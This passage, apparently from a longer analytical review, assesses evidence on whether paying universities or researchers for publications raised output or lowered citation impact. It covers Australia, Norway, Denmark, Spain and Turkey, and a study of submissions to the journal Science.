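Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked why they differ. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Van den Besselaar and colleagues describe Butler as claiming that Australia's total impact fell compared with other countries, but she measured relative citation impact, which is an average. Butler also found that Australia's share of world papers had risen by 25%, so its share of world citations would have stayed the same even if its relative impact had fallen by 20% (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).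 A rise in total impact therefore does not refute her finding.

A rise in average impact per publication would refute her claim for the years it covers. The reanalysis found such a rise after the funding system began, according to Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects*.

Butler's finding about journals could still be correct. The shift towards little-cited journals that she measured might by itself lower average citations by about 6%, depending on the starting mix. If papers in every quartile gained more than that in citations, the overall average would rise even though a larger share of papers appeared in little-cited journals.

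The two studies also cover different periods. Butler's ranking shows a fall in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which the Bureau also found, while the longer series adds many later years. Impact could have fallen first and then recovered, in which case Butler was right about the decline but wrong to expect it to continue under the formula.

The growth of the payments somewhat strengthens the reanalysis. If counting papers damaged research, the damage should have grown once the government put much more money behind the counts in the early 2000s. A long-run improvement is hard to reconcile with a strong harmful effect, unless something else was raising Australian citations even faster.

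### Replies from Butler and others

The *Journal of Informetrics* published the reanalysis in the same issue as comments by Butler, Hicks, Gläser, Martin, and Aagaard and Schneider, and a response from van den Besselaar and his co-authors.

According to Purnell, Butler replied that her conclusions were not premature, because universities knew about the policy changes and were responding well before the government formally made them. This is plausible for the number of papers, since universities began sending publication lists to the government in 1993, the same year Australia's share of world papers started to rise.

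This explanation is much less plausible for the fall in impact. Most of the fall had happened by 1990, and papers published that year report work that researchers had usually begun a few years before. For the explanation to hold, many universities would have had to be pursuing publication counts by about 1987, some six years before the government first asked for a list. Some universities, such as Butler's University X, did adopt early rules rewarding publication counts, but they would not account for a decline across 15 fields.

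Butler also rejected the idea, which she thought her critics had implied, that papers in low-impact journals must be low-quality. She pointed out that Australian academics had also published more in high-impact journals, though growth there was slower. Her figures by journal quartile support this. But by her own reasoning, the faster growth in low-impact journals cannot show that the quality of Australian research fell.

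Hicks argued that no single year separates the time before the policy from the time after, because universities and departments respond at different times. Butler therefore needs some evidence of what universities were doing in the earlier years before she can place the start early enough to explain the fall in impact, and her critics can't treat every improvement after 1995 as a result of the payments.

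Gläser objected that the influence of the funding formula may get lost at any stage between the national policy and the national citation rate. The government pays universities, and each university turns the incentive into its own rules. Researchers face those rules along with the demands of grant committees, their employers and colleagues in other countries. Any changes they make in their work then combine with what everyone else is doing, through collaboration, peer review and moves between jobs, before appearing in national totals. *Science of science* similarly argues that a causal claim should connect the national policy to what individuals do and then back to the national result.

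Some evidence supports the first step in this chain. Woelert and McKenzie (2018), whom Abramo and colleagues quote, found that Australian universities "overwhelmingly replicate" the main national funding indicators in their internal rules. Their paper appeared long after the period Butler studied, but it fits her report that universities passed the formula on to their departments. The evidence for the next step looks weaker. Interview studies of the Australian, British and Dutch evaluation systems by Gläser and colleagues (2010) and Leišytė and colleagues (2010) found that the need to win outside grants influenced researchers much more than the evaluations did.

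Gläser's argument would go too far if it meant that no one could measure a national policy's effect without tracing every step by which it worked. A trial can show that a drug works before doctors know how, because some patients receive it and comparable patients do not. Australia has no such comparison group, because the government applied the formula to every university at once. Researchers can only compare universities with themselves in earlier years or with different kinds of institution.

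Abramo and colleagues argue that universities would have had no incentive to produce low-value papers if the government had divided the money by total impact instead of the number of papers. The incentive would certainly have been weaker, but it would not have disappeared, since a paper with two citations still adds two to the total. Universities would also have gained a reason to encourage their staff to cite one another. The argument is also based on what the formula rewarded, while the dispute is over whether researchers responded by writing worse papers.

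### What the evidence supports

Aagaard and Schneider applied the usual conditions for a causal claim, which are timing, correlation and the absence of other explanations, and concluded that the available evidence does not support one in either direction. Gläser and Hicks agreed. Schneider and Aagaard had written a study contrasting Australia with Norway, and van den Besselaar's side also disputed that comparison in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017).

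Their verdict is sound for impact, but it is worth separating impact from volume, because Butler's evidence is much better on volume.

Australia's share of world papers rose from 1993, which roughly fits the claim that the formula raised output. Butler's comparison with research organisations outside the formula also supports a link, but it does not rule out the 1988 reforms or a move by academics to indexed journals as explanations. The formula probably contributed to the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

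The claim that the payment formula reduced research impact fails on timing for the period Butler emphasized, because the fall in impact preceded the payments and nearly all of it preceded the first publication lists. The evidence of correlation is also weak, because Butler compared universities with other research organisations on the journals they published in and did not test whether citations per paper fell at universities and held up elsewhere. Impact fell at the same rate in three Nordic countries without such a formula, and the Bureau had identified several other possible causes, such as convergence and falling papers per researcher.

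The order of events supports the claim that paying for output improved quality, at least if the policy began in 1995. But the claim depends on comparing Australia before and after the policy, and many other things changed in those years. By 1992 over a fifth of Australian higher education papers had a foreign co-author, nearly double the proportion in 1981, and jointly written papers receive more citations on average. If this trend continued, it would have raised Australian citations even without the formula, though how far it raised relative impact would depend on whether other countries were also collaborating more.

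Denmark is another reason for caution. According to Purnell, Aagaard and Schneider found that Danish output and citation impact recovered from a downward trend in the 1980s and kept improving for two decades. The upturn coincided with a major change in how Denmark used its public research money, but they found the relationship between the two too complicated to establish. Denmark did not introduce a publication formula until late in that recovery. A country's impact can therefore fall and recover without payments for papers, and Australia's may have done the same.

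Butler was more careful than many who cited her. She called her explanation a hypothesis for which she had found support. But the titles of her papers implied that they explained the effects of a funding formula, and later writers treated the Australian result as an established case of payment raising output and lowering impact. Her evidence supports the claim about output reasonably well. Australian researchers published more, and their output grew fastest in little-cited journals, but there is no good evidence that the formula reduced the impact of Australian research.

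There is also no good evidence that the formula left impact unchanged. It could have lowered impact by less than other factors raised it. For example, if collaboration and spending would have raised relative impact by 10% and the formula lowered it by 4%, researchers would have seen a rise of about 6% and might have credited the formula with it. To find out whether this happened, they would need to know how Australian universities would have done without the payments.

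### Australian policy after 2002

The Australian government started planning to assess research quality long before the dispute over Butler's data. In the mid-2000s the main argument for change was based on Britain's national research assessment and a newer scheme in New Zealand. The government designed a Research Quality Framework, in which panels would judge selected work from each university. The Labor government that took office at the end of 2007 cancelled it and created Excellence in Research for Australia, which the Australian Research Council first ran in full in 2010. Expert committees rated each field at each university, relying mainly on citations in the sciences and on peer review in the humanities. The ratings affected only a small part of universities' funding, and publication counts stayed in the block grant formulas.

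The first full round also graded journals in four tiers, from A* to C. In 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, dropped the grades after finding that some university managers were using them to set publication targets for their staff. Butler said managers had also been quick to turn publication counts into an internal rule, but the grades favoured selective journals.

These assessments make it even harder to credit publication counts with the later rise in impact. If universities respond to policies before they take effect, as Butler argued, then from the mid-2000s they had a reason to focus more on citations, while they were still earning money for each paper.

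The government removed publications from the block grant formulas in 2017. It had announced the change in December 2015 as part of a plan to encourage universities to work with industry, after a review by Ian Watt, a former head of the prime minister's department. The new formulas used research income and student completions, and resembled those David Kemp had proposed in 1999.

The removal offers another way to test Butler's account. If the payments were sustaining the growth in papers, output at universities should have slowed after 2017 compared with CSIRO and the hospitals, especially in little-cited journals. The comparison would be clearest at universities that also dropped publication counts from their internal rules, since staff at other universities would have kept the same incentive.

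## Norway's weighted publication points

Norway began paying universities for publications about ten years after Australia, and the scheme's designers knew of Butler's results. The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions (UHR) developed the scheme, which it called the publication indicator, in 2003–04, and the government first used it to allocate funding in 2006. At the time, Norwegian research was less international than Denmark's and had considerably lower citation impact. The government wanted more research and more publication abroad, so it accepted a payment that would raise the publication count. The designers tried to keep researchers from responding with easy papers in undemanding journals.

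### How a publication earns points

A publication earns points only if it appears in an outlet on a national list. Level 1 covers all journals and book publishers that meet the criteria for being scholarly, including outside review of manuscripts. Level 2 covers the leading outlets in each field, which together are limited to about a fifth of the field's output. Institutions and researchers nominate outlets, subject committees discuss the nominations, and a national publication committee decides.

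| Type of publication | Points at level 1 | Points at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

Under the original rule, co-authors split an article's points equally, and each author's share went to their institution. Suppose a researcher in Bergen publishes two articles in one year, each with one co-author in Oslo. The first appears in a level 1 journal and earns one point, so each university gets half a point. The second appears in a level 2 journal and earns three points, so each university gets 1.5. Bergen receives two points in total, three quarters of them from the level 2 article. Under a formula that treated all articles alike, as Australia's did, the two articles would have brought Bergen equal amounts.

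The points determine the allocation of only about 2% of the total funds for universities and university colleges, according to *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014).

The government divided a fixed sum among institutions according to the change in each one's share of all points. For example, a university might have 1,000 of the country's 10,000 points and a small college 100. If the national total rises to 11,000 the next year, the university's to 1,050 and the college's to 150, the university loses money although it published more, because its share has fallen from 10% to 9.5%. The college gains because its share has risen from 1% to 1.4%. An institution that started with no points could only gain, while one with a large share had to increase its points as fast as the national total to avoid a cut.

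### What the weights can prevent

Extra points for level 2 give authors a reason to try a demanding journal first. Suppose an author thinks a level 2 journal has a 20% chance of accepting a paper, and that a level 1 journal would take it after a rejection. Submitting to the level 2 journal first earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 points on average, compared with one point for going straight to level 1. The only drawback is the delay if the level 2 journal rejects the paper. If all papers counted equally, an author who cared only about the money would choose the easier journal to avoid that delay.

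The weights do less to discourage salami publishing, in which authors split one study into several papers. Splitting a level 2 article into two level 1 articles reduces the points from three to two, but splitting it into four raises them to four. Splitting a level 1 article in two doubles its points. Aagaard and colleagues looked for salami publishing and found no evidence that the indicator had led to it.

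Dividing points among authors also removes the gain from adding names to a paper, but it treats fields unequally. A historian who writes a level 1 book alone earns five points. A medical researcher with nine co-authors earns 0.1 for a level 1 article and would need 50 such articles to match the book. Aagaard and colleagues found that the average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as the average medical professor, and the main reason appeared to be the way the scheme split credit among authors. Its designers had assumed that the weights and the splitting of credit would even out such differences between fields. All fields competed for the same money, so the scheme probably moved some of it to the humanities unintentionally, though the sums were modest.

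Critics also complained that the rule penalised collaboration, and Norway later replaced it. An institution now receives the square root of its share of the authors, and 30% more if the paper has an author abroad. With one of four authors, it gets 0.5 points for a level 1 article instead of 0.25. Haugen showed in 2016 that the new rule brought back a reason to add names. The gain grows with the number of authors a paper already has. If four authors at one university write a level 1 article, the university gets one point. If they add a foreign co-author, it gets √(4/5) × 1.3, or 1.16 points. If ten authors at the university add one, it gets 1.24. The 2014 evaluation came before this change, so its reassuring findings apply only to the original rule.

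### Growth without a change in impact

UHR commissioned the 2014 evaluation from a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark. The evaluators analysed publications and citations, surveyed researchers and managers, and studied four institutions in detail. *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems* (Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider, 2015) presents the main results of the same evaluation, so it adds no independent evidence.

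| Measure | Change, 2004–2012 |
|---|---|
| Total publication points | +82% |
| Articles in the Web of Science database | +69% |
| Research staff (from 2005) | +21% |
| Researchers with at least one publication in the year | almost tripled |
| Level 1 publications per publishing researcher | +20% |
| Level 2 publications per publishing researcher | +10% |
| Points per publishing researcher | −9% |

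Points per staff member rose by about 50%, so more staff and more money explain only part of the growth, as the evaluators also concluded. But the number of Norwegian articles in Web of Science had begun to rise before the indicator existed, and the evaluators had no comparable group of researchers outside the scheme. They judged that the indicator "most likely" contributed to the growth but did not estimate how much.

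The figures for individuals are slightly inconsistent. If total points rose 82% while points per publishing researcher fell 9%, the number of publishing researchers must have doubled, rather than almost tripled as reported. The evaluators may have used different groups for different figures, or some staff may have published in 2004 without their institution recording it. In either case, much of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing before. Large universities' share of the points fell, which also suggests that the indicator had the most influence where publishing had been a low priority.

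Points per publishing researcher fell even though publications per researcher rose. The evaluators thought the most likely reason was increased collaboration, because co-authors had to divide the points. The split between level 1 and level 2 publications changed only slightly. For example, if level 2 had made up 20% of a researcher's publications in 2004, growth of 10% at level 2 and 20% at level 1 would have reduced that share to 18.6%.

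Citation impact stayed fairly stable and low by international standards. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that the indicator had probably increased the volume of research but not its quality, if quality is measured by impact. They did not consider this a failure of the design, because the levels were mainly meant to prevent harm. They thought that if the government had wanted publications of the highest quality, it would have rewarded them differently.

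Norway's stable average citation rate suggests that the additional papers were cited about as often as Norwegian papers usually were. If they had been much weaker, the average should have fallen, especially as so many authors were new to publishing, unless established researchers improved enough to hide the fall. If the additional papers were cited at the usual rate, total citations to Norwegian research rose roughly in line with the number of papers. The claim that payment raises volume but not impact therefore fits Norway if impact means average citations per paper, but probably not if it means total citations.

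Aagaard and colleagues found that output rose steadily up to 2012, even though each point was worth significantly less by then. If the total payment is fixed, an 82% increase in points makes each point worth 45% less. Researchers who were responding mainly to money should have slowed down as the value of a point fell.

The government-appointed Hatlen committee reviewed university funding in 2022 with ten more years of data. Its report, *Finansiering av universiteter og høyskoler*, reported that growth in publications sped up considerably when the indicator arrived and later slowed to a rate closer to the growth in resources. The committee thought that such schemes have much of their effect at the start, when managers begin to pay attention to results, and that institutions then keep up the new habits whether or not anyone pays for them. This would explain why the falling value of a point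 did not slow publication before 2012. But a one-off change in habits is hard to distinguish from other changes in Norwegian universities during those years, such as the wider higher education reform that introduced the indicator.

### How managers passed the pressure on

The designers intended the indicator for comparing institutions. In their 2004 proposal, they warned that an outlet's level could not show the quality of a single publication or its author, since good work sometimes appears in less reputable outlets.

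Managers used the points to manage individual researchers anyway. The evaluators received answers from about a third of the nearly 10,000 researchers they approached, and from 219 rectors, deans and heads of department. In most places the money mattered less at lower levels of the institution, but the pressure on individuals remained fairly strong. Managers monitored each researcher's points, set targets, published comparisons and used the results to allocate research resources. Practice varied between departments of the same faculty, and managers in the humanities and social sciences generally emphasized the points more than those in other fields.

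The evaluators blamed this partly on a lack of guidance. Departments had to work out for themselves how to use the indicator and shared little of their experience. The scheme was also easy to misuse because it was so simple that anyone could add up a colleague's points. Departments that tried to stop the points from mattering to individuals found this hard.

This is close to what Butler reported in Australia, where universities passed the government's formula on to departments and sometimes to authors. It also helps explain how 2% of the budget could influence so many people. A researcher whose head of department sets a target of one point a year has a reason to publish that depends little on how much a point earns the university.

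Aagaard and colleagues found no harmful change in national publishing patterns, but they thought institutions' use of the points could still damage researchers' job satisfaction and sense that their work was meaningful. They also expected new researchers to respond more strongly than established ones, so harm might emerge slowly. Citation data up to 2012 would not show either problem.

Many researchers and managers also found the choice of level 2 outlets opaque and suspected that special interests sometimes influenced it. A large share of researchers wanted a third level, but some wanted it to give an extra reward for the most prestigious outlets and others wanted a lower level for textbooks and reports. The evaluators advised against adding levels until the selection process had more support.

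### Weighted points against plain counts

Norway seems to offer a test of whether Australian researchers wrote weaker papers because Australia paid the same for every article. If that was the cause, a country that paid more for articles in selective journals should have avoided the problem. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared the two countries in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* They found that Norway's output rose while its impact remained stable, and saw no sign that researchers had deliberately moved to the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that Norway's experience had been different from Australia's.

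In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström argued that the article's own evidence contradicted its conclusion that the Norwegian model performed better. Their objection fits their reanalysis of Australia, published the same year. If the impact of Australian research rose after the payments began while Norway's stayed level, then Australia's plain count was followed by a better citation record than Norway's weighted points. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch answered in the one-page *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017).

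Their conclusion about Norway cautiously describes two different outcomes without claiming that the weights caused the difference. Their account of Australia is less cautious. They wrote that growth in lower-impact journals led to a general drop in Australia's impact, but they dated the link between publications and funding to 1993, and most of the drop had happened by then. If the plain count did not cause Australia's drop, Norway's stable impact cannot show that weights prevented one.

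The two countries also differed in more than the weights. Norway began with low impact and many staff who published nothing, so its output could grow without taking time from established authors. It also paid for books and chapters, divided credit among co-authors, and sharply increased research funding in the same years. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome.

The evidence for the weights is stronger on where researchers publish. Australian universities' share of world papers grew fastest in the least cited journals, and Norway saw no similar shift. Extra points for level 2 should produce this difference, and the finding doesn't depend on when Australian impact began to fall. The weights may have stopped a drift towards easier journals, but the share of Norwegian publications in the more selective level 2 did not grow, even though level 2 earned three times as many points.

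### Denmark's version

Denmark adopted the Norwegian model at the end of the 2000s, when there was little evidence about its effects. The Danish government wanted universities to compete more for money and had no particular goal for publishing. Some of those involved chose the Norwegian model as "the one that would cause the least damage", according to Schneider in *Publications or Citations*.

Denmark kept the two levels but changed two other rules. Each university involved in a publication received at least a tenth of its points, so a university with one author among 50 earned a share of 0.1 instead of 0.02. This favoured universities that took part in very large collaborations. The government also divided the money in advance between science and technology, health sciences, social sciences, and humanities. Universities therefore competed for money only within each area, so historians did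 not compete with doctors as they did in Norway. But a point was worth different amounts in different areas.

The Technical University of Denmark objected that Denmark did not need the scheme. Denmark had been among the five most cited countries in the world for decades, and its researchers already published internationally. The university questioned risking that position for a small increase in output, and it wanted the government to reward citations instead. It had the highest citation impact in the country, so it stood to benefit from that change.

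Schneider tested the complaint with science and technology papers from 2009, the first full year of publications that counted towards funding. He compared each university's share of papers with its share of points and with its share of citations. High-performing universities would have gained more under a citation formula, as the Technical University argued. But the Technical University already gained the most under the existing points, so it was wrong to call itself a loser. Schneider added that citations are harder for universities to influence, and that a citation formula would probably reward those that were already ahead.

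Schneider's test covers how the money was divided and gives little evidence on whether the points changed behaviour. Danish publishing habits shifted in the following years. Researchers in science and technology moved towards high-impact journals that earned more points, social scientists published more journal articles, and humanities scholars published more in edited books. Health researchers changed little. These shifts fit the incentive, particularly the move towards higher-scoring journals, which did not happen in Norway. But every Danish university was under the same scheme, so there was no comparison group, and the shifts might have happened anyway.

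### The end of the payments

Denmark discontinued its indicator at the end of 2021. In 2022, the Hatlen committee proposed that Norway stop moving money between universities based on publication points. In *Konsekvenser av å avvikle publiseringsindikatoren* (2022), the national publication committee, which was responsible for the indicator, argued for keeping it. The committee wrote that before the indicator, research had been a private matter and activity had been low, but that publishing was now a concern of the whole institution. It also pointed out that institutions used the data more than the government did.

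The government sided with the Hatlen committee. Its reasons, in *Outlook on the skills needs in Norway* (2023), were mostly about how to run universities. It said the funding system had worked well in many ways, but detailed indicators and incentives could lead institutions to adapt to the system instead of setting their own priorities. It wanted to show them more trust. Its argument against steering by many small payments did not rest on any finding that the publication indicator had lowered quality.

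Universities received their last payment for publications in 2024. The ministry used an average of the results for 2020–2022 so that chance variation in one year would not fix an institution's grant at the wrong level, as UHR explained in *Q&A finansieringssystemet for universiteter og høyskoler*. Publications from 2023 onwards earn universities nothing. In the budget proposal for 2026, *Orientering om forslag til statsbudsjettet 2026 for universitet og høgskular*, the only results the Ministry of Education and Research pays for are course credits, completed degree programmes and doctorates. Of these, the payment for doctorates, 500,650 kroner each, is the closest to a payment for research.

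Independent research institutes and the health sector still receive money for publication points, while universities no longer do but must still report their publications, according to *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), a notice from the national register of outlets. Researchers can therefore compare institutions that lost the payment with institutions that kept it, using publications reported in the same way, which was never possible in Australia. If the money was sustaining output, universities should fall behind the institutes and hospitals over the next few years, but they should not if the Hatlen committee was right that publishing had become a habit. As in Australia, joint papers and universities' own targets for staff will make the comparison less clear.

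## Individual bonuses in Spain, Turkey and Finland, and submissions to the journal Science

Australia and Norway paid universities, so researchers felt the incentive only when managers passed it on. Spain, Turkey and two universities in Finland have paid researchers directly. If money makes people write more papers, the effect should be easier to see in these cases.

### Spain's salary supplement

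In 1989 the Spanish government invited researchers at public institutions to submit their past work for assessment. Applying was voluntary, and those who passed received a permanent raise. A permanent raise can be worth much more than a one-time bonus of the same size. For example, an extra 1,000 euros a year from the age of 35 adds up to 30,000 euros by 65.

The number of Spanish papers in the Web of Science began to grow faster at the end of the 1980s, and Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues (2003) argued that the supplement was the main reason. They compared growth before and after 1989 and considered other causes. Investment in science had levelled off, so it did not seem to explain the faster growth. They thought the other factors they reviewed had contributed but could not explain the change by themselves. Spanish policy makers also credited the supplement.

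Osuna, Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez (2010), in *Knocking down some Assumptions about the Effects of Evaluation Systems on Publications*, tested this conclusion with control groups. Researchers eligible for assessment published considerably more papers after 1989, but so did the control groups. Osuna and her co-authors therefore could not confidently attribute the growth to the supplement. They thought it was more likely due to Spain's rising research spending, its growing number of researchers and the maturing of its research system.

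The timing of the growth does not show that the supplement caused it. Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues had shown that growth sped up after the supplement began, and that the other causes they considered did not fully explain it. This points to the supplement only if they had considered every other cause and measured each one properly. Since papers also increased among people outside the scheme, they had probably missed or underestimated some cause common to both groups.

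The two studies also seem to disagree about funding, since one describes investment as levelling off and the other gives higher spending as a cause. Both could be right if spending takes time to affect output. Scientists hired by universities while budgets were growing may keep increasing their output for years after the budgets stop rising.

The comparison with control groups does not rule out an effect of the supplement, because people outside the scheme may also have published more, either by writing papers with eligible colleagues or in the hope of becoming eligible. Asking researchers does not settle the matter either. Cañibano and colleagues (2018) asked members of two prestigious history departments in Spain how the assessments had affected their work, and found no clear match between the answers and the departments' publication records.

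### Turkey's payments per paper

In 1993 Turkey's national research council, TÜBİTAK, began paying authors for individual articles in internationally indexed journals. Yaşar Tonta, an information scientist at Hacettepe University, evaluated the programme at the council's request, using its payment records from 1997 to 2015. Tonta (2017), in *TÜBİTAK Türkiye Adresli Uluslararası Bilimsel Yayınları Teşvik (UBYT) Programının Değerlendirilmesi*, found that the council had paid for about 157,000 publications in those years, 93% of them articles, through some 285,000 payments to authors. The payments totalled 124 million lira at 2015 prices, or about 35 million US dollars.

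Most of the payments were small, averaging 826 lira (about 250 dollars) per article and 448 lira (about 130 dollars) per author. The council set the amount by the journal's standing, at first by sorting journals into classes by impact factor and from 2013 by a formula. Co-authors divided the money equally. By 2015 an article could earn between 500 and 7,500 lira, but an author whose share came to less than 250 lira received nothing.

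These limits favoured articles with few authors over articles in good journals. If two people wrote an article for a weak journal that qualified for the 500-lira minimum, each received 250 lira. If six people wrote an article for a better journal worth 1,200 lira, they received nothing, because each share was 200 lira, which was too small to claim. Tonta recommended that the council stop applying the minimum to journals of low standing and pay more for articles in journals above the world average.

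### Whether the payments raised Turkish output

Tonta used an interrupted time series analysis to test the effect on volume. This method fits a trend to the yearly number of articles before a policy began, accounting for how each year's number depends on the previous one, and projects the trend forward. If the later numbers differ from the projection by more than chance would explain, the policy may be the cause.

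He applied it to Web of Science articles with a Turkish address from 1976 to 2015, which gave him 17 years of data from before the payments. The p-value in the table is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the payments had no effect.

| Year | Estimated extra articles | p-value | All Turkish articles that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 651 | 0.14 | 3,844 |
| 2003 | 826 | 0.16 | 10,662 |
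| 2015 | 1,175 | 0.22 | 28,662 |

None of the estimates meets the usual standard of 0.05. Tonta concluded that the programme's effect on the number of papers was negligible, and repeated this in English in an article on the same data, Tonta (2018), in *Does Monetary Support Increase the Number of Scientific Papers?*

"Negligible" is too strong for 1997, when the estimated effect of 651 articles would have been 17% of Turkey's output. The standard error is 431, so the true effect could plausibly have been zero or more than 1,400 articles. The test did not detect an effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

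The model's figures are also hard to interpret. Its trend after 1993 rises by about 43 articles a year, but Turkish output rose by nearly 1,400 a year between 1997 and 2015. Because the model uses year-to-year changes, its estimates may describe additional growth per year instead of additional articles. In that case the extra articles would have accumulated, and the estimated effect would be much larger than it appears in the table, though no less uncertain.

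According to the payment records, the council paid for 72% of Turkish articles in 2004 and 28% in 2015. The number of articles it paid for stayed near 10,000 a year from 2007 and then fell to about 8,000, while the total kept rising. Turkish output more than doubled between 2004 and 2015 even though an author's chance of being paid fell by more than half, so something other than the payments must have driven most of the later growth.

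Tonta also compared articles with other kinds of publication, such as letters, notes and book reviews. In the last decade of his data, the council paid for only a few hundred of the 4,000 to 7,000 published each year, yet they increased faster than articles. He used them as a control group but acknowledged that it was imperfect, since the council did pay for some of them. Another weakness is that the same researchers probably wrote both kinds.

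There were several other reasons for Turkish output to grow. Around the time the payments started, the Council of Higher Education made international publications a criterion for academic promotion, and some universities added their own incentives. The number of academics was rising. The Web of Science also began indexing more regional journals, and the number of indexed journals published in Turkey rose from eight in 2006 to 75 in 2010, which added articles to the national count even if academics weren't writing more. *Research funding in Turkiye* (2025) points to another cause, a 2005 reform of TÜBİTAK's research funding, after which output and visibility rose until the momentum faded after 2015.

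Most of these changes would have made the payments look more effective than they were. The promotion rules, for example, began at about the same time, so any jump in Tonta's series would have included their effect. Tonta found no clear jump, which is some evidence against a large immediate response to the payments.

Tonta's explanation is that the sums were too small to matter to most authors, and he suggested concentrating the money on a few promising projects. This is plausible, but it limits what the Turkish case can show about larger payments. He also wrote that payments per paper tend to have little or no effect on productivity, which goes beyond his evidence, because a payment worth several months' salary may have an effect even if one of 130 dollars does not.

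### The journals and citations of Turkish papers

The council's stated aim in 1993 was to encourage international publication. In 2013 it changed the aim to raising the impact and visibility of Turkish papers. Turkey then ranked 18th in the world by number of publications, but only one paper in five was cited more than the world average. Tonta quotes a comparison of ten countries that had each gained at least 40 journals in the Web of Science expansion. Turkey came last for 2004–2015, with field-adjusted citations at 0.72 of the world average. India (0.73) and Brazil (0.76) were slightly higher, while Spain (1.15) and Australia (1.32) were above the world average.

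Low citation impact does not show that the payments lowered it. Tonta reports that Turkish papers had been moving into journals with lower impact factors, but he suspects that promotion rules were a main reason, because universities counted papers with little regard to their quality. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019) compared the citations and journals of paid and unpaid Turkish papers, and argues that subsidies do not always increase citation impact.

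The payment rules did reward publishing in some rarely cited journals. Between 2006 and 2015 the council paid for 9,622 articles in 79 journals published in Turkey, about a tenth of the articles it supported. Of the 70 journals with an impact factor, 56 were in the lowest quartile of their field.

Arts and humanities journals had no impact factor, so until 2012 the council paid for their articles at the highest rate. It paid 740,000 lira for 234 articles in one of them, a journal of Turkish culture called *Türk Kültürü ve Hacı Bektaş Veli Araştırma Dergisi*. That was 3,161 lira per article, compared with about 470 lira in the other Turkish journals. The Web of Science eventually listed 412 articles from this journal, of which 389 had never been cited and the other 23 had a total of 26 citations. This is an extreme case and a small part of the programme, but it shows how weighted payments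 can reward the wrong outlets when the measure used to set the weights is missing. The council ended the special rate in 2013.

A second Turkish payment, an allowance for academics, took effect at the end of 2015. *Pros and cons of the new financial support policy for Turkish researchers* reports that it motivated researchers to spend more time on academic work. Output rose in national journals, in international journals outside the main citation indexes, and at conferences. This is more favourable than Tonta's result to the claim that payment raises volume, and it resembles the Australian pattern, in which output grew most where publishing was easiest.

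### Submissions to the journal Science

Franzoni and colleagues studied 30 countries using records that the journal *Science* gave them for 2000–2009. The records cover 110,870 submitted research articles, of which the journal accepted 8,138 (7.3%). Submissions rose by more than half over the period, but the journal kept publishing about 800 articles a year, so the acceptance rate fell.

They assigned each paper to the country of its first author and modelled each country's yearly count. The model controlled for research spending, lasting differences between countries, and changes that affected all countries in the same year. It also included a variable that switched from zero to one when a country introduced an incentive. For submissions, the coefficient on that variable was 0.198, which on the model's logarithmic scale corresponds to a 22% increase (e^0.198 = 1.22).

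The authors then separated the incentives by type. The table shows their coefficients as percentages, converted in the same way, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Type of incentive | Countries and starting years in the study | Submissions | Published papers | Range for published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for institutions | New Zealand 2002; Australia, Belgium, Norway 2006; Denmark 2008; Italy 2009 | +24% | +21% | −6% to +56% |
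| Cash bonus | China 2001; South Korea 2006; Turkey 2008 | +46% | −2% | −46% to +78% |
| Salary and promotion | Spain 2001; Germany 2004 | +12% | +34% | +11% to +63% |

All three types of incentive were associated with more submissions, and cash bonuses with the largest increase. Only incentives tied to salary and promotion were associated with a statistically significant increase in published papers. If submissions rise by 46% and publications stay level, the acceptance rate must fall by about a third, which is close to the direct estimate of a 32% fall for countries with cash bonuses. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that authors send a rejected paper to one journal after another, which takes up the time of more editors and referees.

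Cash bonuses may tempt people to submit weak papers on the off chance of acceptance, while career incentives encourage them to do better work. The bonus schemes partly fit this explanation. South Korea paid about 3,000 dollars for a paper in a few key journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and Chinese institutes offered their largest sums for the same journals. Turkey paid the same amount for every journal in its top class, so its bonus gave researchers no special reason to choose *Science*.

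The evidence for this reading is thin, however. The estimate for career incentives rests on two countries, and Spain has only one year of data before its incentives began. The estimate falls from 34% to 24% when the model controls for international collaboration and each country's share of the journal's editors. With the same controls, the fall in acceptance rates for cash bonuses is no longer statistically significant. The ranges for published papers overlap too much to show that career incentives work better than other incentives. For cash bonuses, the range runs from a loss of nearly half to a gain of over three quarters, which is too wide to conclude that bonuses had no effect on success.

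Most of the data on cash bonuses comes from China, which accounts for nine of the combined 15 years that three countries had such bonuses, by the study's dates. As with Spain, the only earlier year for comparison is 2000. Chinese science changed in many other ways over that decade, and the model had little data to separate the effect of the bonuses from the effects of those changes.

Some of the starting dates are also doubtful. Franzoni and colleagues date Turkey's bonus to 2008, but TÜBİTAK had been paying authors since 1993. They date Australia's policy to 2006 and name the Research Quality Framework, which the government cancelled before using it. Australian universities had earned money for publications since 1995. They date Spain's policy to 2001, when a new agency began to evaluate candidates for tenure and promotion, but the salary supplement had already existed for twelve years.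 In these cases the model compares a country that was already paying for publications with the same country a few years later, so it cannot measure what happened when payment began.

Franzoni and colleagues state that they "cannot test for causality", but elsewhere in the supporting material they make the causal claim that introducing a policy "generates" a 22% increase in submissions. They list other limits, including the reliance on one journal and the lack of data on individuals. Without such data, they could not tell whether more scientists were submitting papers or the same scientists were submitting more often. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested another explanation, that a wider pressure to publish might cause both incentive schemes and weak submissions.

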